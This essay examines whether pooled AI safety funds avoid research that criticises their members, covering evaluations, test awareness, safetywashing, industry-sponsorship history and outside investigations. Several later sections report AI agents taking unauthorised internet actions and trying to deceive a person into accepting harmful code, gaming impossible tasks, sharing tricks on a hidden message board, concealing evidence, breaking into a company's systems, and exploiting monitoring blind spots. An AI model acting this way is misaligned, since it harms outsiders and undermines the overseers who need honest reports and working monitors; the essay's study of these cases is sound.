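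Staff changes may also help explain the missing round. Geoffrey Irving and two members of the alignment team left the institute to start Resolution. A fund whose main strength was one team's view of neglected theory would be hard to repeat without the people who held it. The timing fits, but no public statement links their departure to the missing round.

Whatever the cause, the episode is the reverse of Scharpf's joint-decision trap, in which an outdated policy survives until everyone agrees to end it. A research fund lapses unless its members choose to pay again.

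If the institute now offers grants by itself, it might keep the same topics or might just as easily return to those of its earlier programmes. If it returns to them, the researchers who spent the spring preparing alignment proposals would lose out, and comparing successive rounds would not show that loss.

### What the multi-agent funders want

The newest pool is a 2026 funding call of up to $10 million from Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, with support from Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org. The funders planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026, so the evidence so far is the text of the call, which lists four priorities.

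Under *sandboxes and testbeds*, researchers would build artificial marketplaces and workplaces to observe many AI agents at once, which is mostly evaluation. Under *the science of agent networks*, they would use a mix of theory and experiment to study how groups develop abilities and failures that no single agent has. For example, a thousand trading agents might each follow a sensible rule and still set off panic selling. *Agent infrastructure* covers the systems agents use to prove their identity, build a reputation or commit to a deal. The funders want researchers to stress-test these systems, which is close to red-teaming. *Oversight and control* covers ways to monitor large populations of agents and limit the harm they do together.

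Evaluation is therefore a large part of the call, but only one of the four priorities is mainly about it. The subject is also fairly new. Google DeepMind points out that most safety evaluations test models in isolation, so a benchmark for groups of agents would fill a gap.

The announcement also shows that the members found common ground in a topic on which the pool's main funders already had plans. It links the call to two existing Schmidt Sciences programmes, on trustworthy AI and on AI agents, and to ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, which deals with coordination between agents.

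That is literally a common denominator, but not necessarily a low one, since members who already pay for similar research alone have shown more than a lack of objection to it. But they may add little by paying for it together. This procedure would never select a topic that matters greatly to one member and not at all to the others, whereas such a topic did emerge when the AI Security Institute wrote a call and invited others to join.

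### What members fund alone

Schmidt Sciences belongs to all three pools and has published its own detailed funding priorities for 2026 in *The Science of Trustworthy AI*. One part is about why systems that look well behaved in training pursue the wrong goals later. Another covers better evaluations and training methods that change what a model has learned, not just what it says. The last deals with oversight of systems more capable than their supervisors, and with groups of agents.

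The agenda lists 32 sets of priority questions before it turns to groups of agents, and eight of them fall under the science of evaluation. That is a quarter, well below the AI Safety Fund's seven out of 11. The comparison is rough, because the agenda lists questions rather than grants, and Schmidt Sciences may receive or accept far more proposals on some questions than on others. Still, if the agenda reflects Schmidt Sciences' preferences, the AI Safety Fund leans much more towards evaluations than Schmidt Sciences would on its own.

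In its agenda, Schmidt Sciences also wants evidence that an evaluation measures the property it claims to measure, that the result predicts how a model will behave in real use, and that the test still works once developers start training models to pass it. A fund could spend all its money on evaluations that meet this demanding standard, and its research would be far from cautious and routine. Project titles like those on the AI Safety Fund's list don't show which projects would meet the standard.

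The Alignment Project looks much closer to what Schmidt Sciences would choose alone. Schmidt Sciences' agenda includes two questions that the project's grantees study: when models change their behaviour because they know they are being tested (the Tübingen group), and how to estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in any finite set of tests (Jiang). The agenda also lists debate among the oversight methods that researchers should study, although Schmidt Sciences wants experiments, whereas the AI Security Institute had emphasised proofs.

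The pool was a bolder choice for the AI Security Institute than its other grant programmes. The institute says its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, concentrates on security problems such as cyber-attacks, misuse and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Its earlier systemic safety grants dealt with AI's effects on areas such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. These are serious subjects, but few people would dispute that a government should study them.

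Canada's contribution shows something similar. Brooks reports that the four alignment grants brought CIFAR's own AI safety programme to 16 projects. The programme also includes research networks on AI-generated evidence in the legal system and on linguistic inequality. Those topics could easily cause political arguments, but they don't depend on disputed predictions about what advanced AI will do.

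| Member | Some of what it funds alone | What it has backed in pools |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Cyber-attacks, misuse, safeguards, effects on infrastructure | Alignment theory and the control of AI systems |
| CIFAR | Synthetic evidence in courts, linguistic inequality | Game theory, statistics and physics applied to alignment |
| ARIA | Formal verification, coordination between agents | Alignment research, multi-agent safety |
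| Schmidt Sciences | Misalignment, evaluation science, oversight, groups of agents | Evaluations, alignment research, multi-agent safety |

Evidently, one member can fund narrower research through a pool than outside it, while another funds more contested research. The institute and CIFAR may have used the pool for subjects that their other programmes didn't cover, so the table can't show how they would have spent the same money without the pool. But it does contradict the idea that members always keep their adventurous projects for themselves.

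Some independent funders support research further from current AI practice than any identifiable grant from the pools. For example, none of the ten known Alignment Project grants is as far from current practice as the agent foundations work that Coefficient Giving supports through Resolution, though one of the other 50 grants might be.

### The missing subject

None of the 21 identifiable grants is mainly about governance, and the multi-agent call excludes pure policy work. By contrast, the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures have a call for governance work, with no company money behind it. They are offering grants, mostly of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea could gain influence over AI and use that influence to make the technology safer. They also want ideas for helping the United States and China to coordinate. In explaining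 why, they discuss human extinction and the possibility that a company or a small group could use AI to gain power that nobody could check.

The two foundations that funded that call had to persuade only each other. An AI company would have reason to keep its name off it, since some of the resulting proposals might constrain its business. A government might also hesitate, because grantees could criticise its foreign policy or advise other countries on how to bargain with it.

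The absence of governance work from the pools would be better evidence of caution if their members had already funded such work on their own. Schmidt Sciences has no partners to satisfy when it sets its own agenda, yet that agenda is also confined to technical research. Technical funders often leave policy to others because their staff and reviewers are scientists.

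## Whether evaluations and red-teaming are the safe choice

The AI Safety Fund's preference for evaluations counts against it only if evaluations are uncontroversial and do less good than the work they displace. Researchers dispute both points, and the answers vary greatly by type of test.

### Measuring danger and reducing it

A test that finds a model dangerous protects people only if someone acts on the result. In a document quoted in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, Apollo Research says that evaluations would identify dangerous or misaligned systems, which should make companies less likely to release them, and that alarming demonstrations might persuade governments to regulate. Alfour objects that the effect on companies depends on laws that require outside audits and oblige companies to act on the findings. He wrote in 2026 that no such laws existed, and that he knew of no model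 whose release an outside test had blocked or delayed.

Several commenters disagreed. One listed the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and believed that evaluators had often helped pass such laws. Another pointed out that legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody yet knows how to run. On this view, evaluators are developing tests that a later law can require.

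Alfour also thinks evaluators have the burden of proof backwards. By searching for evidence of danger, they accept that companies may carry on until somebody finds it. He would make the companies prove that their work won't kill everyone. The first commenter sympathised, but replied that anyone who wants a new law already has to persuade legislators that it's needed.

Alfour says evaluations have become the default project for people who want to prevent extinction, and that they crowd out the effort to pass regulation. One commenter agreed that the money given to METR and Apollo would have done more good at Palisade, a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour. Another couldn't see how evaluations took anything away from regulation. Nobody in the exchange gave figures for the people or money involved.

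Alfour's complaint gives little support to critics who want pools to fund more alignment theory, because the neglected work he has in mind is political. *The Field of AI Alignment* is closer to their view, but Wentworth criticizes most of the field in it, not evaluators in particular. Alfour also says that ControlAI, which he advises, cites Palisade's report on models that resist shutdown and Anthropic's results on models that resort to blackmail. Both come from tests of model behavior, so he evidently objects less to testing than to tests that reassure people.

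So evaluation is a contested agenda too. Informed people dispute how promising it is, but they aren't members of the pools.

### When a model recognises the test

A more technical objection is that models may recognize when they are being tested. The Tübingen group is studying this problem, called test awareness, with its grant from the Alignment Project. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by asking 12 models to distinguish 413 records of models taking tests from 333 records of models doing real work. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best model 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of closed models, the newest did best. Two of the paper's authors work at the AI Security Institute, which relies on such tests.

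Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often a model notices a test unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study of a Claude model's internal workings that found signs that the model thought it was being tested in about 26% of problems on a programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites contrary findings that models that mention a test often behave more safely, and that adding or removing such thoughts changes how often they act covertly. One outside evaluator declined to give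 an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

This problem most affects tests of what a model tends to do, because a model that would deceive its users can behave honestly during a test. Tests of what a model can do are less affected. A model might withhold correct answers or look for a way to cheat, but recognising a virology test doesn't give it the knowledge to answer the questions. Most of the AI Safety Fund's evaluations appear to test ability, so they are less exposed to this objection than tests of honesty would be.

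### Safety scores that follow general ability

The best-known evidence against safety benchmarks is *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper in which Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether the benchmarks measured anything separate from general ability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put the scores in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the first principal component, *PC₁*, the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. Each model's capability score is its row of *B* multiplied by *PC₁*.

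Finally, they compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, after adjusting the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

| What counts as safer | Benchmark | Correlation with general ability |
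|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting automated attempts to get past safeguards | TAP | −42.8% |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | WMDP | −87.5% |

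Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to general ability, so a company could improve its score on those just by training a larger model. They partly blamed grant applications, which give researchers a reason to describe ordinary AI research as safety work. A pool that counted benchmarks as safety research without checking them could easily fund some of this ordinary research.

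The last row of the table matters most for the AI Safety Fund, because many of its evaluations concern biological and cyber risks. More capable models do worse on WMDP, where knowing more counts as less safe, so a company can't use it to pass off a bigger model as a safer one. Ren and colleagues judged that tests of this kind generally aren't prone to safetywashing. But if a test ranks models in nearly the same order as general ability does, it adds little about which model is the most dangerous. It can still show how models compare with human experts.

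In the study, Ren and colleagues also criticised alignment theory, the work that critics think evaluations displace, as "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research on machine learning safety. They would have been disappointed if a pool had moved its money from benchmarks to theory, but they weren't neutral either, since most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that develops benchmarks.

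These correlations describe the models and benchmarks of 2024. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined newer benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of these benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Its correlation with a standard knowledge test depended on the scoring method. The correlation was 0.71 for accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe.

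They also found a flaw in R-Judge's main score, which gives no direct credit for recognising that a record is harmless. Anyone who answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models. The safety rankings also differed between benchmarks. Among the 18 models that took all three main tests, a small Llama model came first at not carrying out harmful tasks and last at recognising harmless records. It may have come first partly because weak models fail at harmful tasks just as they fail at other tasks.

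*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 such benchmarks and concludes that they address many risks with immature methods. A funder could take this as a reason to stop funding benchmarks, or equally as a sign that building a good one is a hard research problem. In the second case, evaluations would be a less cautious choice than they seem.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

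SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with the AI Safety Fund's support, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The benchmark now has a substantial public record. It isn't on the list of 11 later grants, so the fund presumably supported it in the first round, which was by invitation.

The test has 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. It leaves out openly hazardous material, but the skills it covers could help someone make either a vaccine or a weapon. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that 57 virologists helped develop it, drawing on problems from their own experiments. To compare models with people, the developers gave experts questions in their own specialities, excluding any they had written or reviewed.

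The questions are hard even for specialists, who got 21.1% right on the part without images. In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts, and its newer o3 model did better than 95%. A year later, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and the model scored 52.0% on the full test, beating every expert who had taken it. Of the models SecureBio had tested, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already beaten every expert.

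Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public tests of biological knowledge, though the virology test was an exception at the time. A score of 52% still leaves room to compare models with one another, but comparisons with experts are becoming less useful, because a model that outscores every expert can't rank any higher against them.

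Developers use the test in their own safety reports. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 describes it as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", according to *Biological weapons development*, a TakeoverBench page that tracks models' scores. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gave results for Beam, another developer's model, on the questions without images. It placed Beam among the highest-performing models, but cautioned that the test measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

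Pooling seems to have helped here. A company could have built its own virology test, but its rivals would have had less reason to adopt it, and outsiders less reason to trust it. This partly answers quinn's worry about philanthropists paying for what companies would buy anyway, because the companies might have bought a test, but probably not the same one.

Members seem comfortable with the test, since they choose to use it, but its results support demands that could cost them money. The AI Frontiers commentary, whose writers present the findings as their own, recommended that companies filter dangerous virology by default and vet the researchers who need it. It warned that some companies had set their thresholds for concern so high that a model as skilled as a virologist might not reach them. It also claimed that public models raise biological risk by orders of magnitude, a claim that goes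 far beyond what a multiple-choice test can establish.

The commentary's advice on evaluations was "Do not bottleneck work on evals." Companies can take months to build safeguards, so those that wait for a test to prove the danger will start too late. The critics make the same objection, that evaluations measure danger without reducing it, but this advice came from people who had just published a measurement themselves.

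A laboratory study comes closer to measuring the danger itself. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, agreed to fund one in which novices attempt a laboratory procedure, some with help from an AI model and others with only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and security experts reviews the results, and its review determines whether and when they are published. This is reasonable because some findings might help an attacker. But if the results stayed private, outsiders couldn't tell whether they were dangerous or just embarrassing.

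### Findings that developers didn't want

In August 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed that a routine test had gone wrong. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In ten of those attempts, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a person into accepting harmful code, and the person refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

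The institute also blamed itself. It had allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, as evaluators often do to measure the limits of a model's abilities. In some attempts, faulty instructions made the task seem impossible within the rules. Nobody monitored the agents as they worked. The institute couldn't say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their targets were real.

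Both companies responded politely. Anthropic said it was grateful for the institute's leadership, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. It also objected that the conditions were "not representative of any of our production models", as quoted in Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deceived cybersecurity tests*. OpenAI pointed out that nobody had told the agents exactly how they could use the internet. It also disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had broken into a real website during a separate test by another firm.

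The test began as an evaluation that any member of a pool might approve. It was meant to compare two practice networks and measure how well models could hack them. The embarrassing result was about how the models behaved, which the test wasn't designed to study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that standard benchmarks fail to capture risks that arise in new settings and on unfamiliar tasks, so they are less likely to produce such surprises. When evaluators give a capable agent an open-ended task, a member can't be sure in advance that the results will be harmless.

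SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 caused less of a stir but also contained unwelcome findings. The model generally refused dangerous requests or redirected them to something safer. However, rewording a request could weaken its refusals, and it sometimes gave part of a restricted answer while declining to help. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. It tested the model with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off, so ordinary users would have been blocked more often.

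### Shared benchmarks and outside inspections

A developer has little to fear from a shared benchmark of misuse risk. Its staff can run the test in private, decide what to do about the result, and describe it in their own words. If the score is alarming, rivals' scores will probably be alarming too. An outside test before release is riskier for the developer when the tester has the right to publish. The tester chooses what to look for, and the findings concern one named product and can appear just as the company is trying to sell it.

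| Question | Shared benchmark | Outside test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it? | Often the developer | An independent tester |
| Who needs to agree? | Nobody, once the developer has the questions | The developer, which controls access |
| Who describes the result? | Usually the developer | The tester, if it has the right to publish |
| What can a bad result affect? | All leading models | One company's product |

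Whether evaluations and red-teaming are the safe choice depends largely on whether the evaluator has the right to publish. A company could welcome an inspection under a non-disclosure agreement like METR's, because it would learn about any problem before the public does.

The pools seem to have funded mainly benchmarks, methods and studies, and none of their known grants is for testing a particular model before its release. The AI Safety Fund originally limited its grants to deployed models, which ruled out such tests. Its later awards include FutureHouse's benchmarks and Faculty AI's automated red-teaming, both of which developers could use themselves. Some of the other projects could produce results that are awkward for a company without needing its permission. The University of Illinois researchers, for example, can presumably study commercial agents as ordinary customers. The Alignment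 Project's two known evaluation grants concern how far to trust test results.

Caution is one explanation for the missing inspections. Another is that grant-making is too slow. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week, while the Alignment Project took roughly seven months from opening applications to announcing its grants. In that time, a company could have released a model and begun work on its successor. A call for proposals suits slow work such as building a benchmark. To inspect new models, a pool would need to keep testers on contract and get its member companies to promise access and the freedom to publish in advance.

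A developer that helps pay for a benchmark can't control everything that other people later do with it. Through the AI Safety Fund, OpenAI helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, an outside organization, then used the test in its inspection of GPT-5.5 and reported that OpenAI's new model beat every virologist.

A high share of evaluations is, by itself, weak evidence that a pool is timid. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a timid pool has an 80% chance of mostly funding evaluations, and a bold pool has a 60% chance because its members may think measurement is the biggest gap, as many people did in 2023. Someone who initially thought timidity and boldness equally likely should, after seeing a list full of evaluations, put the chance of timidity at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%.

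Now suppose the same person learned that the pool's members could block publication of every test it had funded. If 90% of timid pools and 30% of bold ones would have that record, this fact alone would raise the chance that the pool is timid from 50% to 75%. The AI Safety Fund's grant titles don't show who can publish what, so its critics would learn more from reading the grant agreements than from counting benchmarks again.

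## Whether companies and governments pay for research that criticises them

The AI pools are only a few years old, and their grant agreements are mostly private. Joint research funds in other industries have lasted for decades, so their records show what happened when members disliked the findings. One American fund published such findings, while another spent more than 40 years helping its members avoid them.

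### Car makers and the Six Cities study

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit founded in 1980, funds research on air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry usually each pay half of its core budget. The agency sets limits on vehicle emissions and the industry has to meet them, so each side had reason to distrust studies that only the other had paid for.

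HEI's best-known test concerned a study it hadn't commissioned. *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities* (Dockery, Pope and colleagues, 1993), known as the Harvard Six Cities study, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. It found that the death rate, adjusted for smoking and other risks, was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on the study when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis.

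HEI appointed a team with access to the original data. The team checked samples against the original records, repeated the main calculations, and then tried other statistical models and other possible explanations for the difference between cities. *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study of Particulate Air Pollution and Mortality* (Krewski, Burnett and colleagues, 2000) reported a 28% increase in deaths, close to the original 26%. It also confirmed the main result of the larger American Cancer Society study, on which the EPA had also relied.

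HEI's rules made it hard for either sponsor to suppress such a result. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the research. A separate committee, which has no part in choosing it, reviews the finished work and publishes a commentary. Sponsors sit on neither committee, and HEI promises to publish the results of every study it funds. Sponsors can still influence which questions HEI studies, because they suggest topics when it plans its programme.

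The divided budget probably helped as well, because car makers that quit HEI in protest would have left the science to the agency that regulates them.

Even so, the reanalysis was fairly easy for both sponsors to support, because each could hope to be proved right. The finding also didn't single out cars, since fine particles come from power stations and factories too. Paying someone to look for harms that nobody had yet alleged would have been a harder test for the car makers.

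### The tobacco companies' council

In January 1954, the main American cigarette companies announced in newspaper advertisements that they would pay for research into tobacco and health. Their joint fund later became the Council for Tobacco Research. It had a scientific advisory board and gave grants to researchers at respected universities, so it looked much like an independent fund from the outside.

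The council spent much of its money on the basic biology of cancer and other diseases, and comparatively little on whether cigarettes caused them. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012) describes how this helped the companies present the danger of smoking as an open scientific question. Even sound research could serve that purpose. *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe about the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues, 1991) surveyed scientists with council grants. The vast majority believed that smoking was an addiction that caused serious and often fatal diseases, but the council didn't need to corrupt them because it was paying them to study something else.

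The advisory board also didn't choose all the research. *Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program* (Bero, Barnes and colleagues, 1995) drew on internal documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. It found that industry lawyers had chosen some "special projects" outside the board's normal scientific review, to help the companies in court and in political disputes. The council closed after the companies settled with US states in 1998.

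HEI and the council were both joint funds with industry money and scientific advisers, so neither of those features explains the difference. The tobacco companies were commercial rivals, but they all wanted the same answer about whether smoking killed people, whereas HEI's sponsors wanted different answers from its research. HEI also had no separate way for a sponsor's lawyers to commission studies, and its reanalysis directly addressed the question in dispute.

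On this comparison, a regulator or a sceptical foundation could do more than another AI company to protect research that criticises a pool's members, but only if it wants that research done and the companies can't block it. Under a unanimity rule, one car maker could have overridden the EPA's interest in the Six Cities study.

### What studies of sponsorship have found

Two case histories could easily be exceptions. Researchers have also reviewed the evidence on industry sponsorship more systematically, mostly in medicine and public health. These reviews cover company sponsors in general, not pooled funds, and many of the sponsors were funding research on their own products.

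In *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) reviewed 36 articles on which questions companies pay researchers to ask. Nineteen compared research topics by type of sponsor and showed that companies tend to favour work on marketable products and activities. Seven drew on internal company documents and described strategies to reshape whole fields around topics that supported the companies' legal and political positions. The other ten used surveys and interviews, and the researchers who took part were generally aware that sponsorship could affect their priorities.

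This was a scoping review, which maps the available evidence but doesn't combine it into one estimate of the effect's size. The comparisons of topics also can't show what would have happened without the companies. A drug company may fund drug trials because it knows about drugs, and public funders may leave those trials to industry and spend their money elsewhere.

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) examined whether company-sponsored studies reach more favourable results. Their review for the medical research network Cochrane, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, included 75 papers that each compared groups of drug or medical device studies by sponsor.

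| Outcome | Evidence | Industry compared with other sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 25 papers, 2,923 studies | 1.27 times as likely (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 papers, 4,583 studies | 1.34 times as likely (95% interval 1.19 to 1.51) |

If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones did. Lundh and colleagues also found that the written conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often. The sponsored studies were no worse than the others on most standard measures of quality, and they more often reported adequate blinding, which means that patients or researchers didn't know who received which treatment. A reviewer who checked only the methods would have missed the pattern.

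Companies could get more favourable results honestly, by sponsoring trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. They could also compare a drug with a weak rival or leave disappointing results unpublished. The review can't show how much each of these contributes.

For AI pools, the evidence on research agendas is more relevant than the evidence on results. An AI company with one vote among 16 is poorly placed to alter the results of a project in Tübingen or Toronto, but it has a much better chance of influencing the topics in the call. Lisa Bero, who has studied conflicts of interest for decades, co-authored both reviews and the study of the tobacco lawyers, so these three sources aren't fully independent.

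### A resignation from the Partnership on AI

The AI industry had a joint body with civil society before it had a pooled safety fund. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice with outside groups. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned in October 2020 and wrote in its resignation letter that it hadn't found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also saw a shrinking role for groups like itself.

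Nonprofits made up more than half of the Partnership's members, so the companies were in the minority. In a 2019 report, the Partnership warned American courts against relying on software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. But that criticism was mainly of courts and their suppliers, and did the founding companies little harm.

The Partnership is a forum, so Access Now's departure is not direct evidence of how a fund chooses grants. It does show that having many independent members may not be enough if the companies can listen to them and carry on as before. A research fund has an advantage over a forum because its grantees can publish a finding whether or not it persuades any company, as long as the grant agreement allows it.

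### Who paid to investigate OpenAI's agents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face led to the most prominent outside investigation of an AI company so far. OpenAI itself asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse what its agents had done, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher did the work. METR took no payment from OpenAI for it, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

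METR is funded mainly by donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It now also refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its founder, Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

Two members of the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute and Schmidt Sciences, have helped to fund METR, which scrutinises a fellow member, OpenAI. They did so outside the pool. METR doesn't say when they gave or how much, and a general donation isn't a commission to investigate OpenAI. Still, neither funder seems to regard METR as too awkward to support.

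METR also thanks what it calls pooled funds, including those of the philanthropic advisers Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. Donors to these funds can evidently combine their money and still support an organisation that publishes bad news about AI companies. This suggests that the presence of companies in a fund is more likely than pooling itself to hinder research that criticises members.

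Stan reported that Redwood's funding came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, so the investigation could be done without OpenAI's money. But Coefficient Giving has financial ties to OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* pointed out that OpenAI had also provided METR with AI processing worth roughly $400,000 at list prices. That is nearly as much as the average grant in the AI Safety Fund's second round. A fully independent investigator would have needed to find that money elsewhere or do without most of the analysis.

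### What OpenAI let the investigators see

OpenAI first invited the three researchers for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI gave them more than 1,000 transcripts, many extremely long, so they relied on AI models to read most of them. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found that those models often accepted the rogue agents' own reasoning too readily. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, said the team learned some of the most important facts, such as how the agents had organised themselves, only on its last day.

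The researchers still produced 91 pages of unflattering detail about OpenAI. The company had accidentally given its agents impossible tasks. More than 1,000 agents worked out how to get a passing score anyway, shared tricks on a hidden message board, and covered up evidence of what they had done.

OpenAI controlled the scope more tightly than the findings. The investigation covered mainly the week from 7 to 13 July, although the agents' activity had gone on for about two months. It left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to fix the problem. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought the break-in at OpenAI probably mattered more for judging how serious the episode was. The researchers also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. OpenAI said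 its own researchers couldn't use it either.

One commenter on the LessWrong post claimed that OpenAI had broad editorial control and that nobody should call the report independent. The researchers stated that, except where they said so, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is good evidence that redaction didn't distort the conclusions they reached, but it doesn't cover events they weren't allowed to study. The commenter's stronger point was that OpenAI could decline to invite METR next time. METR acknowledged in its report that its work depends on good relationships with companies, so an investigator can need a company's goodwill even if it refuses the company's money.

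Other commenters partly defended the exercise. OpenAI extended the visit when the first two days were too short, and outsiders learned far more than they would have from the company's own account. OpenAI said that the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would improve its support for later investigations.

The terms of OpenAI's other outside reviews differ a good deal, as the following table shows.

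| Review | Access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Three researchers, six days on site | A 91-page report, with a statement about redactions |
| Pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring | Two researchers, three weeks | A broad summary, with redactions that the researchers couldn't disclose on their own |
| Apollo Research's assessment | Six people, four months | Two reports, with reasons for any limits |

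The pilot review ran from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher, who got deep access to OpenAI's code and documents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61 pages. So although the researchers had better access, there was less disclosure. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in its live safeguards, but the researchers hadn't checked this.

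OpenAI agreed terms with METR, Apollo Research and two other assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but it can't request the removal of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

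Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, partly because OpenAI will choose which of its staff Apollo can speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the term about staff access is published, so readers can check it. HEI's reanalysts worked with the disputed data under scientists whom neither sponsor employed, whereas OpenAI's assessors have to negotiate each contract with the company they are assessing.

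Apollo also has a grant from the AI Safety Fund, to which OpenAI contributes, for its work on monitors for scheming. Apollo is now examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. The grant is the closest known link between a pooled fund and an investigation of one of its contributors, but it paid for a tool, and OpenAI arranged the investigation separately.

### Criticism of products and criticism of conduct

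Pools have paid for several projects that could embarrass their members. For example, the University of Illinois study of agents that operate computers and the Tübingen project on test awareness could each reflect badly on members' products. These projects count as research critical of members under a loose definition, but may not under one that requires the likely findings to threaten a member seriously.

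No identifiable grant funds research into a named member's conduct, such as whether it kept its safety promises, misled the public or ignored its own staff. Such findings would concern one company's decisions and could help a court, a regulator or a rival, whereas findings about products usually apply to the whole industry, and a company can respond by fixing the product. Tobacco companies protected themselves mainly against findings about their product, since the product was the problem. The AI companies in these pools seem more willing to tolerate findings about theirs.

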